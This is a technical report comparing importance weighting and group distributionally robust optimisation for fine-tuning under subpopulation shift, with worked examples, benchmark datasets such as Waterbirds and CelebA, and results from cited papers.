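# Weighting training data toward a known target or protecting the worst-off group: the trade-off in robust fine-tuning

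## Groups, changing proportions and how success is measured

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The network might be ResNet-50, an image model, or BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For a classifier, the loss on an example is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data as they are. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), because "risk" in statistics means expected loss.

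A model's average error depends on the proportions of the groups it is averaged over. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a healthcare risk model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients. In the region that will use the model, the group makes up 30%, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gives errors on these patients a third of the weight they will have in use.

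Developers can reweight the training data to match the 30% figure if they know it. If they don't, or if they want the model to work for minority patients however few there are, they can instead train to improve its performance on whichever group has the worst results. The two methods often produce different models from the same data.

Here, a group is a subset of the data that the developer defines in advance, often by combining the label with some attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A mixture is the list of proportions in which the groups occur, either in a dataset or among the inputs the model receives in use. The target mixture is the one the developer expects in use.

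### One sum, three choices of weight

Suppose there are m groups, and write R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ for a model's expected loss on each. The model's risk under a mixture with proportions w₁, w₂, …, wₘ is

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all minimise a sum of this form, and they differ only in where the weights come from.

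- **ERM** uses the training proportions.
- **Importance weighting** uses the target proportions. In practice it multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its group's target proportion to its training proportion. In the hospital example that is 3 for minority patients (30/10) and about 0.78 for everyone else (70/90). When the target gives every group the same proportion, the method is balanced weighting.
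- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) fixes no weights in advance. For any candidate model it puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and it searches for the model whose highest group loss is lowest.

Group DRO may look like the odd one out, since a maximum is not obviously a weighted sum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from a more general aim, which is to do as well as possible under the least favourable mixture of the groups. Imagine an opponent who inspects the finished model and then picks the mixture. The sum is linear in the weights, so the opponent can never do better than to put everything on the worst group. The worst mixture is thus always a single group, and the two aims are the same. (The actual training algorithm shifts the weights gradually instead of jumping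 from group to group.)

Sagawa and colleagues also assume that the developer knows each example's group during training but that the model does not receive it in use. This creates the trade-off, because a single predictor has to serve every group. If the model received the group too and could apply a separate rule to each, the weighting of the training data would matter much less.

### What has to stay the same

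Importance weighting and group DRO both assume subpopulation shift, meaning that the proportions of the groups change between training and use but the distribution of data within each group does not. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, describe this shift as two mixtures of the same component distributions in different proportions. In the hospital example, the assumption requires that minority patients in the region resemble those at the academic centres and that their records relate to their outcomes in the same way.

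If the regional patients are older, or their doctors record diagnoses differently, the group losses R₁, …, Rₘ themselves change. Reweighting the old losses does not correct for this, and a low worst-group loss on the old data does not guarantee a low one on the new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of a bird-photograph benchmark, and most of the methods it compared lost accuracy on their worst group.

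In a more extreme case, a group has no training data at all, so there is nothing to upweight. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalisation and distinguish it from subpopulation shift. Their example is a tumour detector trained on data from some hospitals and then used at a new one. Real problems can combine the two. In their satellite-image dataset, for example, the test images come from regions seen in training but from later years.

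Whether a change counts as subpopulation shift also depends on how finely the developer divides the data into groups. A change in the mix of species is a shift within the group "waterbirds on land", but it would be a change in group proportions if each species were its own group. Finer groups make it safer to assume that only the proportions change, but they leave fewer examples in each group.

### Four benchmark datasets

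Much of the evidence on images and text comes from four datasets. Each has a spurious correlation, meaning that an attribute predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct. A model that relies on the attribute does well on the large groups and badly on the small ones.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
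| CelebA | blond or not | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 in WILDS | depends on the grouping |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group counts, but its table swaps "land" and "water" for both the birds and the backgrounds. The corrected counts are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

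CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% of other pairs. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the standard split of MultiNLI so that half the data went to validation and testing, to get enough rare examples to measure accuracy on them.

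Results on CivilComments can be compared only after checking which version of the dataset each one used. The dataset holds comments on online articles, and the attribute is which of eight identities a comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Koh and colleagues cross the eight identities with the two labels to get 16 groups. These groups overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and they exclude comments that mention none. Idrissi and colleagues also describe a coarse version of the same 269,038 comments, with four groups formed by crossing the label with whether a comment mentions any identity. Its smallest group has 12,731 comments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark study of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, use 148,304 training comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

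Each group combines an identity with a label, which gives 16 groups instead of eight. Koh and colleagues point out that without the label, two identities could show equal accuracy even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

### Three accuracies and the mixtures behind them

Training minimises loss, but papers mostly report accuracy, the share of examples a model classifies correctly. Accuracy has three common versions, and a made-up classifier tested on data with the group sizes of Waterbirds shows how much they can differ. It correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land.

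*Average accuracy* weights each group's accuracy by its share of a stated mixture, which in most benchmarks is the training mixture. Here it is 96.9%. *Adjusted accuracy* is the plain mean of the group accuracies, which is the accuracy when all groups are equally common. Here it is 83.5%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four group accuracies, here 60%. It is the accuracy under the least favourable mixture, so the accuracy on any mixture of these groups is at least that high.

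If the classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong, average accuracy falls only to 96.2%, while adjusted accuracy falls to 68.5% and worst-group accuracy to zero.

Average accuracy corresponds to the training objective of ERM, adjusted accuracy to that of balanced weighting, and worst-group accuracy to that of group DRO. None of the three measures accuracy under the developer's own target mixture, unless that target is the training mixture or the uniform one. Most results tables would therefore omit the figure needed by the hospital with 30% minority patients. If a paper reports the accuracy of every group, though, a reader can calculate accuracy for any mixture by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the mixture and adding the results.

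Terminology is inconsistent across papers. Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, as this report does. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) uses "adjusted average accuracy" for group accuracies weighted by training proportions, which is nearly the opposite. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024), Holstege, Wouters and colleagues use "weighted average accuracy" for an average with equal weights.

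Raw test accuracy on Waterbirds can mislead because the test set mixes the groups very differently from the training set. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues instead report an average of the group accuracies weighted by the training proportions. *DRoP* (2024), a study of how to discard training data, plots both the raw and the weighted average.

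Worst-group accuracy has a statistical weakness because it is a minimum over noisy estimates. A calculation in *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a family of image benchmarks that combine classes with visual styles, shows that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, even if all groups have the same expected accuracy and spread. More groups also make it more likely that one of them is unusually hard, and small groups make the problem worse. Worst-group accuracy over 16 groups is therefore not directly comparable with worst-group accuracy over four. Koh and colleagues averaged their CivilComments results over five training runs, instead of the three they used for most other datasets, because the small groups made the results vary so much.

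Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that adjusted and worst-group accuracy rise and fall together. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found the same when it varied the training mixture and tested on a balanced one. This suggests that either measure can help tell good models from bad ones. The correlation is weaker evidence about a choice between two good models, because the two measures could still trade off among the best few.

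Mean group accuracy and worst-group accuracy can also differ a great deal. Kim and colleagues ran TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on a simulated problem with four groups that were equally common in the test data. When two of the groups together supplied 90% of the training data, the mean group accuracy was about 66% and the worst-group accuracy about 31%.

Neither measure covers precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. In the results that Yang and colleagues plotted, the precision of the worst class tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. This omission is serious in medical diagnosis, where false alarms also cause harm.

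### A model with two groups

The conflict between the objectives is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Holstege and colleagues use a linear regression in which two groups, 0 and 1, differ only in their intercept. An outcome y depends on some inputs x through

y = a + (slopes × x) + noise

where a is 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. The slopes, the noise and the distribution of the inputs are the same in both groups, and the inputs average zero. The fitted model may use only one intercept, b, for everybody.

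Suppose the data are unlimited and training puts weight p on group 1 and 1 − p on group 0. The inputs carry no information about the group, so training recovers the true slopes, and the only open question is b. Under squared error, the loss above the unavoidable noise is b² for group 0 and (1 − b)² for group 1. Training minimises

(1 − p)b² + p(1 − b)²

The derivative is 2(b − p), so the best intercept is b = p, the weight on group 1. The losses above noise are then p² for group 0 and (1 − p)² for group 1.

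Let group 1 have share q in use. The loss above noise under that target is

(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term, q(1 − q), is the loss from using one intercept for two groups, and no choice of p reduces it. The first term is the extra loss from training for the wrong mixture. It is also the model's regret at q, meaning its loss there minus the lowest loss any model of the same family could reach.

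With the hospital's numbers, a training share of 0.1 and a target share of 0.3, the three objectives come out as follows.

| Objective | p | Loss, group 0 | Loss, group 1 | Loss at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Importance weighting | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Importance weighting has the lowest loss at the target, as it must when the target is correct. Group DRO has the same loss there as ERM, because 0.5 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.3, but it cuts the minority group's loss from 0.81 to 0.25. Balanced weighting would also give p = 0.5 because this model is symmetric, but it doesn't always agree with group DRO.

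The two groups conflict by construction in this model, because any intercept that suits one is wrong for the other. Not every dataset has this conflict. In Waterbirds, a bird's shape identifies it on either background, so a good enough network could in principle serve all four groups at once. Asiaee and Aryan's analysis also covers the case where both groups have the same best predictor. Every mixture then leads to the same ideal model, and the weights affect only how much random error comes from having limited data.

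## Weighting training data toward a known target

A developer who knows the target mixture can train for it directly. In the hospital example, the developer has no records from the region that will use the model, but can approximate them by giving minority patients more weight in the existing data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) connects this to importance sampling, a statistical technique from the early 1950s for estimating an average under one distribution with samples from another.

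### The identity behind the weights

Let z stand for one example (an input together with its label), and let L(z) be a model's loss on it. The expected loss in use is the sum of P_target(z) × L(z) over all possible examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by the example's probability in training gives

Σ P_target(z) L(z) = Σ P_train(z) × [P_target(z) / P_train(z)] × L(z)

The right-hand side averages the loss over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. Weighting every training example by its ratio therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated samples. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

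The division requires P_train(z) to be positive wherever P_target(z) is. If the region's hospitals treat children and the academic centres treated only adults, no weight can make up for the missing data on children. Training examples of a kind that never occurs in use do no harm, because they get a weight of zero.

For photographs or medical records the ratio would normally be very hard to work out, since it involves the probability of one particular photograph. Subpopulation shift removes this difficulty. The probability of an example is its group's share times its probability within the group, and the within-group probability is the same in training and in use, so it cancels. What remains is the familiar ratio of the group's target share to its training share. The developer needs only one number per group, and every group that will occur in use must occur in training. On Waterbirds, a target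 with equal shares gives these weights:

| Group | Training examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |

One photograph of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 photographs of landbirds on land.

### When the weights change the answer

If one model is best for every group, it is also best for every mixture of the groups, so the weights can change the ideal model only if no single model is best for all of them.

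The classic result of this kind comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Shimodaira showed that if the model family doesn't contain the true relation, the best weight as the amount of data grows without limit is the ratio of target to training probabilities. If the family does contain it, equal weights are best. For example, when you fit a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where along the curve most of the points lie, so the weights matter. If you fit a curve of the right shape instead, you get the same curve from any stretch of it, given enough points.

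Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that if one setting of the parameters makes a model predict the true probabilities at every input, that setting is best under any distribution of inputs. The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss at each input, so no other setting can have a lower average loss, however the inputs are weighted.

Even a large network can need weights when the groups are defined partly by the label, because changing the groups' proportions then also changes the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a blurred photograph fits all four Waterbirds groups equally well. The best probability to give "waterbird" is then the share of waterbirds, which is 23% in the training mixture and 50% in a balanced one, so no single answer is right for both, however flexible the model. The best fit can thus differ between groups either because the model is too simple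 or because the inputs don't determine the label. The regression with two intercepts was an example of the second, since its inputs carried no information about the group.

If the groups agree on the best model, weighting has no benefit in the long run, but it still has a cost.

### What the weights cost

A weighted average leans on fewer examples than a plain one, so it varies more from sample to sample. Effective sample size measures by how much. If the examples are independent and their losses all have variance v, the plain average of N losses has variance v/N. An average with weights w₁, …, wₙ has variance v × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². Setting the two equal gives

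effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With balanced weighting on Waterbirds, each group carries a quarter of the total weight, and the formula becomes

16 ÷ (1/3,498 + 1/1,057 + 1/184 + 1/56) ≈ 652

The 4,795 weighted photographs therefore have an effective sample size of about 652, meaning they are equivalent to about 652 equally weighted ones. The waterbirds on land account for 73% of the sum of squared weights, so the effective sample size depends mostly on how many of them there are. Adding 56 more would raise it to about 1,026, while adding 1,000 more landbirds on land would raise it by less than two.

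CelebA loses a similar fraction of its data to balanced weighting, but its 162,770 photographs are still worth about 20,000. A linear classifier on fixed features might hardly notice the loss there, and on Waterbirds it might well. (The formula assumes equal variance in all groups, so it is a rough guide to how hard training will be.)

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this cost into guarantees. Suppose the developer chooses among H candidate models using n training examples, with losses between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest weight and E[w²] the mean squared weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true loss on the target exceeds its weighted training loss by at most

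2M(log H + log 1/δ) / 3n + √( 2 E[w²] (log H + log 1/δ) / n )

The weights average one, so n / E[w²] is the effective sample size, and the square-root term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that size. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that depends on E[w²], so this dependence is not just an artefact of a loose proof. If the family includes a model that is always wrong and the largest weight is not too large for the sample size, then with some fixed probability at least one model's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √((E[w²] − 1) / 4n).

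Weights that vary continuously with the input can do much worse than group weights. In a two-dimensional classification problem, Cortes and colleagues drew training points with a narrower spread than the target's. At 0.75 of the target's spread, the weighted classifier learned the task quickly. At 0.3, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, because a few points far from the centre received enormous weights and determined the result. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives the general condition that a weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite. Group weights always meet this condition if there are finitely many groups and each has some share of the training data, but they can still be large, like the 21.4 on Waterbirds.

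Practitioners often cap the weights at some maximum. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. A cap discards information when large weights reflect a real difference between the training and target data. Cortes and colleagues got faster learning by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into bands and giving each example the average weight of its band. This is the same as ordinary training if there is only one band, and full importance weighting if each example has its own band. The best number of bands was in between, which suggests that a developer might do better by correcting only partly for the difference between training and target data.

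### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

A developer can change how often training draws each group instead of multiplying the losses. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few random examples, computes the gradient (how the loss changes with each parameter) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Drawing the groups in their target proportions gives the same gradient on average as weighting the losses.

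An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that the two methods nevertheless behave differently, because the gradients vary by different amounts. Let a group have training share s and target share q, and let the gradients be g₁ for that group and g₀ for everyone else. For a model with one parameter, the variance of a single-example gradient is

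- **resampling:** q g₁² + (1 − q) g₀² − (mean gradient)²
- **weighting:** (q²/s) g₁² + ((1 − q)²/(1 − s)) g₀² − (mean gradient)²

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the training data (s = 0.1) and half of the target (q = 0.5), and its examples have a gradient of +1 while all others have −1. The gradients average to zero over the target, and the variance of a single-example gradient estimate is 1 with resampling and 2.78 with weighting.

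In their simplest example, a model has one parameter θ, and the loss has two low points, at −1 and +1. Group 1 pulls θ toward −1 when θ is negative, and group 2 pulls it toward +1 when θ is positive. Group 2 makes up 60% of the target, so +1 is the better low point, but it makes up only 10% of the training data, so its examples get a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from group 2 moves θ by three times its distance from +1, so θ overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. A run that starts at 1.1 goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6, then crosses zero and ends up at −1. Under resampling, each draw from group 2 halves the distance to +1, and the run stays there.

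A smaller learning rate or a larger batch would reduce the problem. In a second toy example, An and colleagues found that a weighted run could still drift to the wrong low point at a learning rate of 0.12. Their theory covers only one-parameter problems, but resampling also did better than weighting in their experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

Resampling makes training more stable, but it adds no information and doesn't increase the effective sample size. If a developer balances the groups in Waterbirds this way, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 21 times in every 4,795 draws.

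A cruder form of resampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 photographs, about a third of the effective sample size under balanced weighting, so it ought to be clearly worse. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with balanced sampling of the full data and found little difference in worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Balanced sampling | Discarding examples |
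|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The gaps are within the variation between runs. Discarding examples was also much faster, at 5 minutes per pass over the data instead of 33, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. Effective sample size evidently doesn't capture everything that matters when fine-tuning a large network. A pretrained network may need few examples to learn which features to use, and seeing the same 56 photographs repeatedly makes them easier to memorise.

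### The best weight in a linear regression

If full weighting costs too much variance and ERM aims at the wrong mixture, the best weight for a limited dataset should lie between them. Holstege and colleagues worked out where for the regression with two intercepts. As before, p is the weight that training puts on group 1 and q is the group's share in use. Let s be its share of the n training examples, d the number of input features, σ² the variance of the noise, and a the gap between the two intercepts. For large n, the expected loss above the noise is approximately

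a² [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] + σ² (d + 1)/n × [p²/s + (1 − p)²/(1 − s)]

The part with a² is the bias term, which equals the loss with unlimited data. The part with σ² is the variance term. The model estimates d + 1 coefficients (the slopes and the intercept), and each adds σ² divided by the effective sample size.

The bias term is lowest at p = q and the variance term at p = s. Both are quadratic in p, so setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives a weighted average of the two shares:

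best p = (q + ηs) / (1 + η), where η = (σ²/a²) × (d + 1) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training examples in the two groups. A large η moves the best weight toward the training share. η is large when the data are noisy, the model has many coefficients, the groups differ little, or one group is small.

Take 1,000 training examples, 50 features, a noise variance of 1 and an intercept gap of 1. Group 1 makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target. Then η is 51 × (1/900 + 1/100) ≈ 0.57, and the best weight is about 0.36.

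| Weighting | p | Effective sample size | Bias term | Variance term | Loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.410 | 0.051 | 0.461 |
| Full importance weighting | 0.50 | 360 | 0.250 | 0.142 | 0.392 |
| Best weight | 0.36 | 580 | 0.271 | 0.088 | 0.359 |

This loss includes 0.25 that no weighting can remove. With the best weight, the remainder is 0.109, almost a quarter less than the 0.142 under full weighting.

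The size of the dataset decides how much this matters. With 10,000 examples the best weight is 0.48, and full weighting is nearly perfect. With fewer than about 570, the formula puts ERM ahead of full weighting even though ERM aims at the wrong mixture. (The approximation gets worse as the dataset shrinks, so the exact crossover shouldn't carry much weight.)

Compared with full weighting, the best weight lowers the average loss but raises the minority group's loss. Full weighting gives both groups a loss above noise of 0.39. At the best weight, the majority's loss falls to 0.21 and the minority's rises to 0.50. The calculation minimises average loss on the target mixture, regardless of how that loss is divided between the groups. A developer who chose a 50% target to protect the minority, rather than as a forecast, would have reason to reject the best weight.

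### A bound for other models

Asiaee and Aryan extend the argument beyond linear regression. They consider two groups and a loss that is convex and smooth in the parameters, plus a penalty on large parameters that makes the best solution unique. This setting includes logistic regression with a squared penalty. It excludes training a whole neural network, but can include training only the final layer while the other layers stay fixed.

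Writing p, q and s as before, they bound the expected extra loss on the target by

A (p − q)² + B (p²/n₁ + (1 − p)²/n₀)

B is multiplied by one divided by the effective sample size. A grows with G², where G is the difference between the two groups' gradients at the model that is best for the target. If G is large, a small change in the mixture moves the ideal model a long way. B grows with L², where L is a cap on how fast the loss can change as the parameters change.

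The weight that minimises the bound is

p = (1 − γ)q + γs

where γ is between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it pulls the estimate away from the unbiased choice and toward a more stable one. Substituting their constants gives

γ / (1 − γ) = (4L²/G²) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

This has the same structure as η in the regression. The shrinkage is stronger when the minority group has few examples and when the groups are similar, which makes G small. If both groups have the same best model, G is zero, γ is one, and ERM is optimal. As both groups grow, γ goes to zero and full importance weighting becomes optimal.

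The result is more useful as a general guide than as an exact procedure. It minimises an upper bound on the loss, which does not necessarily minimise the loss itself. The proof also omits a first-order term when it converts random error in the parameters into loss on the target. That term may not be zero unless the ideal model for p also minimises the target loss. The regression supports the same conclusion without this step, so the overall result probably holds, but the constants are less reliable.

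In practice, a developer wouldn't know the constants, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying eleven values of γ from 0 to 1 and keeping the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data. In their simulation with a training share of 0.1 and a target of 0.5, the best weight was about 0.30.

### Learning the weights from data

With more than two groups, the best weights need not all lie the same fraction of the way between each group's two shares. Holstege and colleagues therefore learn the weights. Their two-level procedure starts by setting aside part of the training data as a validation set.

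1. At the inner level, it fits the model to the remaining data using the current group weights.
2. At the outer level, it measures the fitted model's loss on the validation set, using the full importance weights for the target.
3. It calculates how that validation loss would change if each group's training weight rose slightly. A result from calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives the answer without refitting the model for every possible change.
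4. It adjusts the group weights to reduce the validation loss, rescales them to add up to one, and returns to the first step.

After 100 or 200 rounds, the procedure keeps the weights that had the lowest validation loss. The method is meant to improve on full importance weights, but the outer level still uses them. There they only measure the loss on the target, and for that they are unbiased. The outer level also chooses very few numbers (four on Waterbirds), so it is less likely to overfit than a model with thousands of coefficients. The drawback is that the validation examples can't be used to fit the model.

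The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training examples. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text, then applied last-layer retraining, which keeps the network's features fixed and refits only its final linear classifier. This keeps the computation manageable. It also avoids the problem that weights on the training examples have little effect on a large network without enough regularisation.

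They compared standard and learned weights for five methods. Three are meant to improve average accuracy on the target, which here gave every group the same share: weighting the loss, discarding examples from large groups, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which averages several classifiers fitted to balanced subsets of held-out data. The other two, group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), are meant to improve worst-group accuracy. JTT gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the accuracy measure each method is meant to improve, averaged over five runs.

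| Method | Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | adjusted accuracy | +1.13 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Discarding examples | adjusted accuracy | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| DFR | adjusted accuracy | +0.41 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Group DRO | worst-group accuracy | +4.18 | +4.33 | +0.70 |
| JTT | worst-group accuracy | +5.61 | −3.67 | +3.80 |

Twelve of the 15 changes are gains statistically significant at the 10% level, and eight of those are also significant at the 5% level. The 10% threshold is lenient, but chance alone would produce only one or two such results in 15. The three exceptions are all on CelebA, where JTT got worse because the procedure failed to find better weights than an ordinary search had, even on the validation set.

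For a developer with a known target, the relevant rows are those on adjusted accuracy, where the gains are small, at most 1.13 points. The large improvements are all in worst-group accuracy.

Learned weights usually raised worst-group accuracy, even for the methods not designed to improve it. For the weighted loss, the gain was 2.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI. In the regression example, by contrast, the best weight hurt the minority group. One plausible reason for the difference is that heavy weights make a classifier fit the quirks of a few minority examples and so do worse on new examples from the same group, whereas in the regression the extra variance fell equally on both groups. But when the method discarded examples on CelebA, learned weights left adjusted accuracy almost unchanged and cut worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%.

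The theory predicts larger gains on smaller datasets, and Waterbirds, by far the smallest of the three, had the largest gains in adjusted accuracy. Holstege and colleagues tested this more directly by training the weighted-loss classifier on fractions of CelebA. The advantage of learned weights peaked at about 10% of the data and shrank at 5%, probably because the validation set was too small to choose the weights reliably. Partial correction may therefore help most on small datasets, where it is also hardest to work out how far to correct.

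## Training for the worst-off group

Importance weighting needs a target mixture. A developer who has no forecast, or doesn't trust the one available, can instead list all the distributions the model might face and train for the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and the list is its uncertainty set. For an uncertainty set U, DRO looks for the model that minimises

max over all distributions Q in U of (expected loss under Q)

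The choice of U determines the training method. DRO is ERM if U contains only the training distribution, and importance weighting if U contains only a single target mixture. Sagawa and colleagues put every possible mixture of the groups into U, which gives group DRO. The worst mixture in that set is always a single group, so the worst-case loss is the highest group loss.

Group DRO works a little like insurance. In the regression with two intercepts, it set the intercept to 0.5, which gives both groups, and therefore any mixture of them, a loss of 0.25. The model weighted for a 30% minority has a loss between 0.09 and 0.49, depending on the test mixture.

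### The training algorithm

A direct approach would be to find the worst group at each step and train only on that group. An earlier algorithm for group DRO did roughly this, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with all groups equally likely, and draw a training example from it.
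2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that example and η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, so several weights change at once. Suppose a batch from Waterbirds contains all four groups, which still have equal weights. With η = 0.5, one update looks like this:

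| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(η × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.37 |

The model then takes a gradient step in which waterbirds on land count twice as much as landbirds on land. This should lower the loss on waterbirds on land, and their weight will then grow more slowly.

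A step size of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but 0.01 is more typical. At 0.01, the same update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land only from 25% to 25.2%. But the effect builds up because each weight depends on the sum of the group's past losses. If the four losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have half the total weight after 100 updates and 98% after 500.

The weights can settle only when every group that still has weight has the same loss, because a group with a higher loss than the others would keep gaining weight. Groups with lower losses gradually lose weight, so even a large group can end up with almost none if the model does well on it anyway.

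For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges. A loss is convex if, halfway between any two parameter settings, it is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. After T steps with m groups, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

2m √( 10 (B₁²B₂² + B₃² log m) / T )

in expectation, where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups more than doubles it, so fine divisions of the data are expensive.

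Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network. It can cover last-layer retraining. The extra computation is small in either case, and Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time within 5% of ordinary training. (Large networks also need strong regularisation for group DRO to have much effect.)

### The least favourable mixture

Group DRO trains on weighted losses, so a developer might hope to skip the algorithm and use the right weights from the start. With convex losses, such weights exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary expected loss under one particular mixture in the uncertainty set. (The result also requires the model family and the uncertainty set to be convex, closed and bounded.)

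The proof treats training as a game between a developer, who picks the model, and an opponent, who picks the mixture. In the regression with two intercepts, suppose the opponent moves first and chooses a share q for group 1. The developer's best reply is an intercept of q, which gives a loss of q(1 − q). The opponent maximizes this loss by choosing q = 0.5, which makes it 0.25. If the developer moves first, the best intercept is 0.5, and the loss is again 0.25.

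In convex problems, neither player ever gains by moving second, so the developer's model and the opponent's mixture are each the best reply to the other. The model therefore minimises the weighted loss for that mixture, which is what importance weighting does.

The opponent chooses the least favourable mixture, which is the one where the lowest achievable loss is highest. With convex losses, group DRO is importance weighting with this mixture as the target.

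The developer can't know the least favourable mixture in advance, because finding it means knowing how well the best model would do on each candidate mixture, and that takes training. The developer can't infer it from group sizes either. In the regression, the least favourable share was 0.5 because the two groups were equally hard to fit, and it would have been 0.5 whether group 1 made up 10% of the training data or 1%. Balanced weighting amounts to guessing that the least favourable mixture is uniform, and that guess can be poor. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that balanced weighting gave slightly lower accuracy on the worst group than ERM did, while group DRO raised it considerably.

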